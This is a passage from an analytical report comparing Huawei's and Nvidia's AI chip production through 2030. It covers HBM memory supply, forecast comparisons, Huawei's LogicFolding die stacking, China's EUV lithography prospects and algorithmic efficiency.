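"Usable" means what remains after failures in making the memory stacks and the finished chips. Counting only Chinese-made HBM on Huawei's side, the median estimates are:

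| Nvidia's advantage in | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total computing power** | **About 200 times** | **About 100 times** |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

A gap of 200 times means Huawei makes 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia, and a gap of 100 times means 1%. Huawei's actual figure in 2026 is higher, at 3.8%, because most of its chips use either foreign HBM or slower memory.

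Huawei improves greatly on the first ratio. The forecast implies that its supply of Chinese HBM grows about twelvefold, from 23 million GB in 2026 to around 280 million in 2028, while Nvidia's supply roughly doubles. CXMT's planned increase in HBM wafers explains about half of Huawei's growth. The rest depends on CXMT getting about twice as much usable memory from each wafer, mainly through better yields. Epoch AI also assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it.

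Nvidia then offsets much of that gain with faster chips. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra has 256 GB of memory and is slightly faster than the Rubin. Huawei's 960DT uses 288 GB for about a ninth of that speed.

This is also why bringing the 960DT forward helps Huawei less than it seems to. The 960DT is about twice as fast as the 144 GB version of the 950DT, but it also has twice the memory. If HBM supply limits production, Huawei can make only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, which gives it about the same total computing power. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, is the first chip on the new roadmap that gets much more speed from each GB of HBM.

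The 1% forecast leaves out chips without HBM, which is a serious omission. The 950PR provides about 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, probably using Chinese memory. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would continue this approach, but the low-bandwidth 960PR suggests it will. If Huawei made two million 960PRs in 2028 in addition to its HBM chips, its share would rise to about 3%.

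In Epoch AI's projections, Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's HBM-only output through 2028, even at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

### Large-scale smuggling and the optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also tests what would happen if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 per GB, the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The estimate for actual smuggling in 2026 is about $180 million, so Epoch AI is right to call this volume implausible.

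Epoch AI makes a rougher calculation for 2030, assuming that China begins processing 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026 and more than all the DRAM capacity CXMT is expected to have in 2028. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output didn't grow after 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's.

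The calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 in 2030 and that the chip has 384 GB of memory and 16 PFLOPS at FP4. Huawei has since announced 28 PFLOPS at FP4 and 7.2 at FP8. The FP8 figure is slightly lower than Epoch AI's assumption implies. H100-equivalents are based on FP8, so the new specifications lower the range to about 11–16 million.

Logic dies might run short before memory does. If the 980 gets its speed only from more silicon and SMIC's planned N+5 process, each chip would need about ten dies the size of those in the 950. At the 950's assumed yields, making 3–4.5 million such chips would take 60,000–90,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have 80,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2027, but other estimates of its current output are far lower. The optimistic case therefore requires a large expansion in both memory and logic.

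### Huawei's plans and China's official target

Huawei publishes targets for the speed of its chips and the size of its systems, but no production forecast to 2030. According to 财经网, a 960 system will connect 4,096 chips and provide 8 EFLOPS at FP8, and Huawei's network can support clusters of up to a million chips. A million 960s would have about as much computing power as a million H100s, and would probably take up a large part of what Huawei can make in 2027. The plan shows that Huawei has a way to connect that many chips, but not that it will have them. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the event where it presented the plan that it couldn't meet demand.

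ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that China's government wants to quadruple the country's total AI computing capacity by 2030. Capacity had reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, and a month later it was more than 2,450 EFLOPS. Chinese statistics usually count AI capacity at FP16. On that basis, 2,450 EFLOPS equals about 2.5 million H100s, and four times as much would be about 10 million.

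China's target of ten million H100e in use in 2030 is less than half of what Nvidia produces in 2026. It is also less than Huawei would make in a single year in Epoch AI's optimistic case, so Chinese planners either don't expect that case or have set a target they can easily beat.

### Market forecasts that favour China

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply about 86% of a $67 billion domestic AI chip market in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. The bank put their sales at $21 billion in 2026. Some analysts already expect the share to be 90% in 2026. The share is a poor measure of the gap with the United States.

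Under Morgan Stanley's forecast, Chinese suppliers' sales would grow 2.7 times, from $21 billion to about $58 billion. That would pay for 3.6–4.9 million H100e a year at 2026 prices, or 7–10 million if the price of computing power halved. Nvidia should make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. Morgan Stanley's forecast is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's, even though it sounds much more favourable to China. The entire $67 billion market is also smaller than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter.

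Wccftech reports that Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects China's supply of AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, which is harder to reconcile with the other projections. According to Forkast, Bernstein expected the domestic share to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. McGuire, by contrast, expects China's shortage to get worse because demand grows exponentially and production doesn't.

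The evidence from late 2026 favours McGuire. Chinese designers were raising prices, and Huawei had more orders than it could fill. Sean (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Alibaba Cloud* that Alibaba's chief executive expected cloud growth to slow from 53% to 30–45%, and that the company's 20-gigawatt data-centre plan might shrink until its own chips shipped. Huawei expects Chinese AI models to process about a million trillion tokens a day by 2030, up from 500 trillion. Even if that 2,000-fold increase is a sales pitch, a surplus by 2028 seems unlikely unless "demand" means only what buyers can afford.

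Some analysts also expect China to catch up in memory sooner. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes China as one generation behind in HBM, with CXMT shipping an equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and planning HBM4 for 2027. It describes 2028, when the industry moves to newer memory, as a natural chance for China to catch up. Epoch AI puts the lag at two generations.

The larger disagreement is about how much HBM China can produce. In late November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. CXMT's first HBM3E is a real advance, but it doesn't show that the company can supply millions of chips. The lack of known volume production also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which requires nearly a million working Chinese stacks. Either an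 undisclosed Chinese supplier is already making HBM in large quantities, or the estimate is too high.

Nvidia's warnings concern a different kind of competition. Blablová and Rahman report that Jensen Huang said of China in 2025, "We're very, very close." By May 2026 he was saying Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. Nvidia wanted permission to sell in China, so Huang had a commercial reason to say both. The second statement was accurate about sales, but Nvidia can lose almost all its Chinese customers and still increase its lead in production.

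### How much computing power China could use in 2027

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecasts that the computing power available to Chinese organisations will rise from 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. This total includes domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Rented chips would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, and US-designed chips would make up about 65% of the total.

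The starting figure looks reasonable. China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding a year of Chinese production, the H200 sales and a million rented H100e gives 4.3–4.8 million.

The forecast for 2027 is less certain because it predates the November 19 US rule on remote access. If rented computing power stayed at 1 million H100e, the total would reach 7 million instead of 8.8 million. If Chinese companies lost all of it, the total would be 6 million, still 30% more than in October 2026.

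The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes the small lag partly to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Forecasts of the gap in computing power are therefore a poor guide to the future gap in model quality.

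The gap should also last at the largest individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei's main data centre will remain far behind SpaceX's Colossus until at least 2028.

### How well earlier forecasts have done

Several forecasts from 2025 can now be compared with later estimates. The estimates for 2026 are mostly Epoch AI's, which rely partly on SemiAnalysis.

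| Forecast | Prediction | Later estimate or result |
|---|---|---|
| Blablová and Rahman, July 2025 | Memory bandwidth could be level by the next generation | Huawei's 950DT has half the B300's |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | Chinese HBM for 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026 | 240,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | Under 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | 1.5 million |
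| Xu, September 2025 | Ascend 950PR in the first quarter of 2026 | On time |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 1–2 million Huawei chips in 2026 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire | 6.75 million Nvidia chips in 2026 | 5.9 million |

Huawei's 2025 output matched McGuire's high case of 800,000 chips, but its share still fell from about 5% in 2025 to just under 4% in 2026, as McGuire had forecast for that case. The share fell because Nvidia's output grew from roughly 10 million H100e to 23 million over the same period, while Huawei's grew by only about 73%.

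McGuire attributes a figure of 200,000–300,000 chips for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but Patel and colleagues' September article gives a number that low only for the chips that Chinese HBM could support in 2026. McGuire may have used an older estimate or confused the two years. Either way, SemiAnalysis's record on 2025 is better than McGuire's account suggests.

Patel and colleagues estimated memory well but were worse at predicting how companies and governments would respond. They dismissed the slower memory that Huawei later used in half of its 2026 chips. They also expected Nvidia and AMD to have almost no competition in China once Huawei's foreign HBM ran out, but Nvidia had stopped shipping there by the end of 2026.

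Forecasts have been too low for China's ordinary memory production and too optimistic about its HBM. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. A year later, SemiAnalysis expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. But CXMT's HBM has repeatedly been delayed, and the forecasts for AI chips depend most on HBM.

### Which assumptions change the result most

The table starts from Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 and changes one assumption at a time. The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's, and the others are rough calculations from its numbers.

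| Assumption | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 1% |
| CXMT's HBM expansion comes a year late | About 0.5% |
| CXMT gets no more HBM from each wafer than in 2026 | About 0.5% |
| Nvidia makes no more chips than in 2026, but they get faster | About 2% |
| Huawei also makes two million 960PRs without HBM | About 3% |
| Nvidia's total computing power stays at its 2026 level | About 4% |
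| Huawei smuggles ten times its Chinese HBM supply | 11% |

A slowdown in US spending would have to be severe to change the projected gap much by 2028. Most of Nvidia's forecast growth comes from faster chips rather than more chips. The forecast implies about 10 million chips in 2028, compared with 5.9 million in 2026, and each would be about two and a half times as fast. If customers bought only as many chips in 2028 as in 2026, they would still get more than twice as much computing power.

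A long slump would narrow the gap more. If Nvidia's output stayed at 23 million H100e until 2030 and China achieved Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would produce between half and three-quarters as much as Nvidia. That combination is unlikely, since a slump deep enough to stop Nvidia's growth would probably reduce investment in China too. Still, it shows that the 2030 forecasts depend at least as much on American demand as on Chinese factories.

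A shortage of electricity could slow the growth of computing power in either country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China. These figures include ordinary data centres, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Ten million Nvidia B300 chips, at 1.2 kilowatts each, would draw 12 gigawatts before cooling, and newer chips may need more. If American utilities can't connect new sites fast enough, some chips could sit unused or go to other countries. Nvidia's production would stay the same for a while, but the computing power in use in the United States would grow more slowly.

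China has more spare power for its smaller supply of chips. If Chinese designers ship three million chips in 2026 and each needs 1.4 kilowatts, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix, the chips will draw about 4 gigawatts. Local grids can still cause delays. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) reports that only 13.6% of China Mobile's AI projects for 2026 were running by November, because the others were waiting for substations. The company plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027, so the delays could leave a lot of equipment idle.

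A war or blockade around Taiwan would change the forecasts more than anything in the table. The projections for Nvidia depend on TSMC continuing to operate, and nearly all leading AI chips come from its factories. If those factories stopped, Huawei could briefly produce more new computing power than Nvidia, provided it could still import the parts and materials its own suppliers need.

Existing chips would keep running, though. By the end of 2026, the United States should have at least 35 million H100e installed. If Chinese companies added 3 million a year and the United States added none, China would need about a decade to reach that level.

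## What could let Chinese chips catch up after 2030?

Huawei's main plan is to stack logic dies, and China is also trying to build its own EUV lithography machine. Stacking should reach Huawei's AI chips around 2030, but American designers can stack denser dies and plan to do it sooner. A Chinese EUV machine would help China much more than its rivals, because TSMC already has EUV, but volume production looks unlikely before the mid-2030s.

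### How LogicFolding works

An ordinary chip has one layer of transistors with wiring above it. Huawei's technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two such layers and joins them, so a signal that would otherwise cross the die can pass directly to the other layer.

*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), by Tingbo He, the head of Huawei's chip unit, explains why folding its circuitry into layers makes a chip faster. A processor can run only as fast as its slowest path, and long wires slow that path down. Folding a square block of circuitry into two equal layers shortens each side, and the distances across it, by 29%. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), Tingbo He reports that wires became 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths.

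Folding also raised the density of Huawei's phone processor from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The higher figure includes the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, and the transistors are no smaller than before. Density rose by 54% rather than 100% because Huawei folded only parts of the chip.

Stacking therefore doesn't get more transistors out of a wafer. If the supply of SMIC wafers limits production, Huawei can use LogicFolding to make each Ascend chip faster, but it will then make fewer chips. Total output of computing power rises only to the extent that shorter wires let the same transistors run faster or use less power.

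The two layers need millions of connections, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding. The manufacturer aligns two wafers, presses them together and heats them. Their oxide surfaces fuse, and the copper pads on each side expand until they join. In some of the most advanced commercial logic chips, these connections are about 10 micrometres apart. Huawei has reached 1.5 micrometres, which fits about 44 times as many into the same area. Its phone chip has 50 million connections, although only 10–15% carry signals.

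The top layer of wiring in such a chip has a pitch of about 0.72 micrometres. If the pads are much further apart than that, signals have to travel sideways to reach one, which adds back some of the wire that folding removed. Huawei says its 2027 phone chip already has a pad spacing of 1 micrometre, and it expects to reach 0.72 within three years.

### Results from Huawei's phone chip

Huawei unveiled its first mass-produced folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on September 7, 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). It appears to be the chip called Kirin 2026 in Huawei's papers. The table compares it with its flat predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro, using Huawei's own measurements.

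| Part of the chip | Power needed for the same work | Performance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor (NPU) | −66% | +141% |
| Graphics processor | −58% | +42% |
| Main processor core | −41% | +18% |
| Signal processor | −25% | No figure |

The AI processor's result is the most relevant to an Ascend, but shorter wires explain only part of it. The old chip had one large AI core and two small ones, while the new one has four large cores that run more slowly and at a lower voltage. A chip's power use is roughly

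P = α × C × V² × f,

where α is how often the circuits switch, C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits and wires, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For the same work, Huawei cut the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 and the clock speed by 63%. Those two changes alone would reduce power by about 85%. It fell by 66%, so α × C must have more than doubled. Huawei got much of the saving by using more silicon, which is harder for a company short of advanced wafers to do across millions of large AI chips.

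The same formula suggests that the AI processor, at full speed, does 2.4 times as much work for about a third more power. This is encouraging for Huawei, but an AI chip that already runs at a low voltage would gain less.

Folding also leaves Huawei with SMIC's less efficient transistors. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core was 20% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro's main core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. If folding reduces the Kirin core's power draw by 41%, to about 2.7 watts, Apple's core is still about three times as efficient.

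### Why an AI chip is harder to fold

A stack needs both of its layers to work. In Epoch AI's example from the first section, a 137-square-millimetre phone die yields 70% and an 800-square-millimetre AI die about 12%. If the manufacturer pairs dies at random, the share of working two-layer stacks is:

- Phone chip: 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%
- AI chip: 0.125 × 0.125 = 1.6%

These figures leave out failures in the bonding itself.

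But the AI example assumes two full-size layers. In the same yield model, two 400-square-millimetre layers are together as likely to work as one flat 800-square-millimetre die. Folding an existing circuit into a smaller footprint therefore doesn't lower the yield. The yield falls sharply when designers use the second layer to add silicon, which Huawei needs to do to make an Ascend much faster.

Manufacturers can avoid most of that loss by testing the dies before bonding them. Out of 1,000 AI dies with a 12% yield, testing would find about 120 good ones, enough for 60 stacks. Pairing all the dies at random would produce 500 stacks, but only about eight would work. However, tested dies have to be placed one at a time, which Tingbo He says is accurate only to around a micrometre. Huawei bonds whole wafers instead because they align better, but this means it can't choose which dies are paired.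 Spare circuits would raise the yield of both chips.

Heat is the other problem with stacking. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.07 watts per square millimetre. Huawei's Atlas 350 card draws almost 600 watts for a chip with 800 square millimetres of logic, roughly ten times as much per square millimetre, though some of that power goes to the memory. Stacking a second layer could double the heat per square millimetre, and heat from one layer must pass through the other to escape.

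Tingbo He argues that engineers can manage the heat by running folded chips at lower voltages and keeping hot circuits in one layer away from hot circuits in the other. The phone chip supports this argument at moderate speeds. But when Huawei ran the chip's processors at full speed, they produced more heat per square millimetre than the flat chip, and data centre operators usually want all the speed an AI chip can provide. The signal processor got hotter even at equal performance, because its area shrank by 40% and its power by only 25%. Huawei says it has fixed this in the 2027 version.

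### Huawei's dates and Nvidia's head start

Huawei plans to use several more generations of phone chips to improve the process. The first folded AI chip will be the Ascend 990, expected around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Folded chips with three or more layers would come later.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, with 400 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's roadmap has only 292 million in 2030. Two full layers of today's circuits would hold at most about 310 million, so Huawei would need a third layer or denser circuits to reach the target. In the May 2026 paper, Tingbo He projects less specifically that density will rise toward 400 million between 2026 and 2035.

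Huawei's method of calculating density also gives higher figures than the usual industry measure. Huawei divides two transistors by the area of one small cell. Ahmad and Wagner measured that cell in the 9030 Pro at 57 by 228 nanometres, which gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre, close to Huawei's 155 million. The industry measure, a weighted average of common circuits, gives 113 million for the same process. If the ratio between the two measures stays the same, Huawei's 400 million would be about 290 million on the industry's measure.

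According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, SemiAnalysis also objects that AMD's MI450X, which stacks its dies too, would score 460 million if analysts counted every layer. That is already above Huawei's target for 2031. Huawei's method is more ambitious in one respect, because it splits a single logic block between layers, while AMD mostly puts different functions on different dies.

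Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Feynman, the stacked chip reportedly due in 2028, would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre if both layers use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. If the Ascend 990 matches the density on Huawei's phone roadmap in 2030, Feynman would still be 1.7 times as dense by Huawei's counting method and about 2.3 times as dense by the industry's. Nvidia could use an older process for one layer, which would reduce its lead.

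Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan is more optimistic about China. In a research note quoted by The Straits Times, he says "the effective gap is narrowing" thanks to advanced packaging, larger systems and better software. These can all improve Huawei's products, but Nvidia is working on them too.

Stacking suits China because the tools for it are easier to get than lithography machines. The Austrian company EV Group makes the main machines for bonding whole wafers, and Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover them. Epoch AI also lists machines that bond single dies as uncontrolled, but a Taiwanese professor quoted by TechSoda says they are strictly controlled. Chips with three or more layers would probably need more copper-filled holes through the silicon, and the United States controls the tools that fill them.

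Huawei also needs design software that can treat two layers as one circuit. TrendForce reports that Peking University researchers have developed such software, which shortened total wire length by 30% in early tests. American companies still dominate the chip design software market.

### What an EUV machine requires

An EUV machine fires lasers at tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning each droplet into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The source has to run steadily at high power for months without coating the nearby mirrors in tin.

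Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors, less than 3% is left, which is one reason the source has to be so powerful.

The mirrors must also be so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be no bigger than a toy car, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of some of these mirrors, and TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* says they take months to make and align.

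Two platforms, called stages, hold the mask and the wafer. They sweep in opposite directions during each exposure, with the mask moving four times as fast as the wafer, and must stay aligned to within about a nanometre. A larger error would print one layer of the circuit out of line with the layer below.

### China's prototype and light source

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Engineers built it partly with components from older ASML machines, and Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to StratNews Global's version of the story. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had made no chips.

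The latest advance is a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed it in October 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and that it needs another three to five years to commercialise the light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, identifies output power and long-term stability as the main problems.

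ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts, nearly 17 times as powerful as a 15-watt source, and could process around 125 wafers an hour. If speed depends only on the power of the source, a 15-watt machine would process about eight. An advanced wafer might need 20 EUV exposures. If both machines ran 70% of the time, the 250-watt machine could then complete about 3,200 wafers a month and the 15-watt machine about 190.

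By this calculation, even a few good machines would matter. All of Huawei's Ascend 950s for 2026 need about 4,400 wafers a month, according to the estimates in the section on production limits. Two machines as fast as ASML's first production models could handle the EUV steps for that many wafers.

### When could China make chips with EUV?

Officials and outside experts give dates that differ by many years. Asia Times reports the government's target for the first chips and the later date that Reuters' sources considered more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) gives the most sceptical view.

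| Source of the estimate | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese advanced lithography machines | Probably after 2030 |
| Experts cited by Jo | Viable EUV machine | Probably after 2036 |

Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but Ahn has yet to hear of its use in mass production.

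Volume production can come many years after the first working chip. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype, built in 2001, to its customers' first sales of chips made with EUV in 2019, according to the Reuters story in Daily Sabah. If China took as long from 2025, it would reach that point in 2043. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China slightly further along, which would mean volume production around 2040.

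China should be faster than ASML in some ways, because its engineers know that the design works and can take apart old machines to study them. But ASML had help from Zeiss, other European suppliers and an American research consortium, as ASML's *Making EUV* describes, and China has to replace most of those suppliers itself. If China nevertheless took half as long as ASML did, it would reach volume production around 2034.

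Optics are the best reason to expect a longer wait. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV machine, backed by Huawei, uses Zeiss lenses. If Chinese suppliers can't yet replace the lenses in an older kind of machine, they will probably take much longer to make EUV mirrors. James puts Chinese production at about five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 similar ones from ASML.

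A Chinese EUV machine would narrow the gap in a way that stacking doesn't, because American designers can already use EUV through TSMC and would gain nothing. With EUV, SMIC could fit more transistors on each wafer with fewer steps, so both the speed of each chip and total output could rise. American designers would still have a lead, since TSMC aims to introduce a 1.4 nm-class process by 2029, years before SMIC is likely to have EUV in volume.

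### Memory stacked on logic

Huawei also wants to bond memory directly onto the logic die, so that data could enter across the die's whole surface. Today the memory sits beside the logic, and data enters through the die's edges. Doubling the length of a die's sides quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so its capacity for arithmetic grows faster than the connections that supply it with data.

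One million connections that each carry a billion bits a second would provide 125 TB/s, almost six times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin. At Huawei's present spacing, they would take up only 2.25 square millimetres. The limit would then be how quickly the memory cells could supply data.

Capacity is a more immediate obstacle. CXMT fits about 0.3 gigabits of DRAM into a square millimetre, according to Ahmad and Wagner. At that density, one layer covering 800 square millimetres of logic would hold about 30 GB, so it would take about five layers to match the 144 GB of an Ascend 950DT. Each layer would lower the yield and make the logic harder to cool.

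American companies would probably gain at least as much from stacking, because they can buy better memory. Epoch AI says Nvidia has long-term plans for the same design. Meanwhile, Nvidia is moving some memory-control circuits from the logic die into the base of each HBM stack. Nvidia says this will provide 30% more bandwidth than the standard version and leave a quarter more area for arithmetic. China could gain more only if stacking let it replace scarce HBM with ordinary DRAM, which CXMT makes in large quantities.

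### New kinds of chip

Other designs try to reduce the movement of data, which Tingbo He says accounts for more than 80% of the energy used in a large AI cluster. Some chips, such as TsingMicro's, calculate inside their memory, while the American company Cerebras keeps large amounts of memory on a chip the size of a whole wafer. Neither design has replaced conventional AI chips for training leading models.

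Huawei is also developing optical links that start beside the chip. An electrical signal would travel about 5 centimetres instead of 100 before being converted to light, and the link could reach 100 metres. The links would make very large systems easier to build, but they wouldn't speed up each chip's arithmetic. American firms have access to similar technology. Ahmad and Wagner's laboratory has already taken apart an optical component of this type from a major TSMC customer.

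An unconventional chip would help China most if it worked well on an older manufacturing process, because SMIC could then make it as well as TSMC could. If the design also benefited from smaller transistors, the US would stay ahead.

### Algorithms that need less compute

A better algorithm can substitute for chips by getting the same result from fewer operations. If a new method halved the compute needed to train a model, a Chinese lab could train today's models with half as many chips. But an American lab could use the same method, so the ratio of their computing power wouldn't change. American labs would learn of many Chinese advances quickly, because Chinese developers often publish their methods.

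An algorithm that needs less memory bandwidth could help China more than one that needs less arithmetic. Epoch AI notes that lower bandwidth needs would make slower memory more useful, and Huawei can get that memory more easily than HBM. In the extreme case, only the supply of wafers from SMIC would limit Huawei's chip production.

The earlier estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity, 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, give a rough upper limit on Huawei's output. If SMIC used all of it for the Ascend 950 and got 20 finished chips from each wafer, Huawei could make 4.8–10.8 million chips a year, or 2.4–5.5 million H100e. That is 11–24% of what Nvidia produces in 2026, compared with Huawei's actual 3.8%. SMIC would then have no advanced wafers left for phones or other AI chip designers. Nvidia could also use the same algorithms to make more chips with less HBM.
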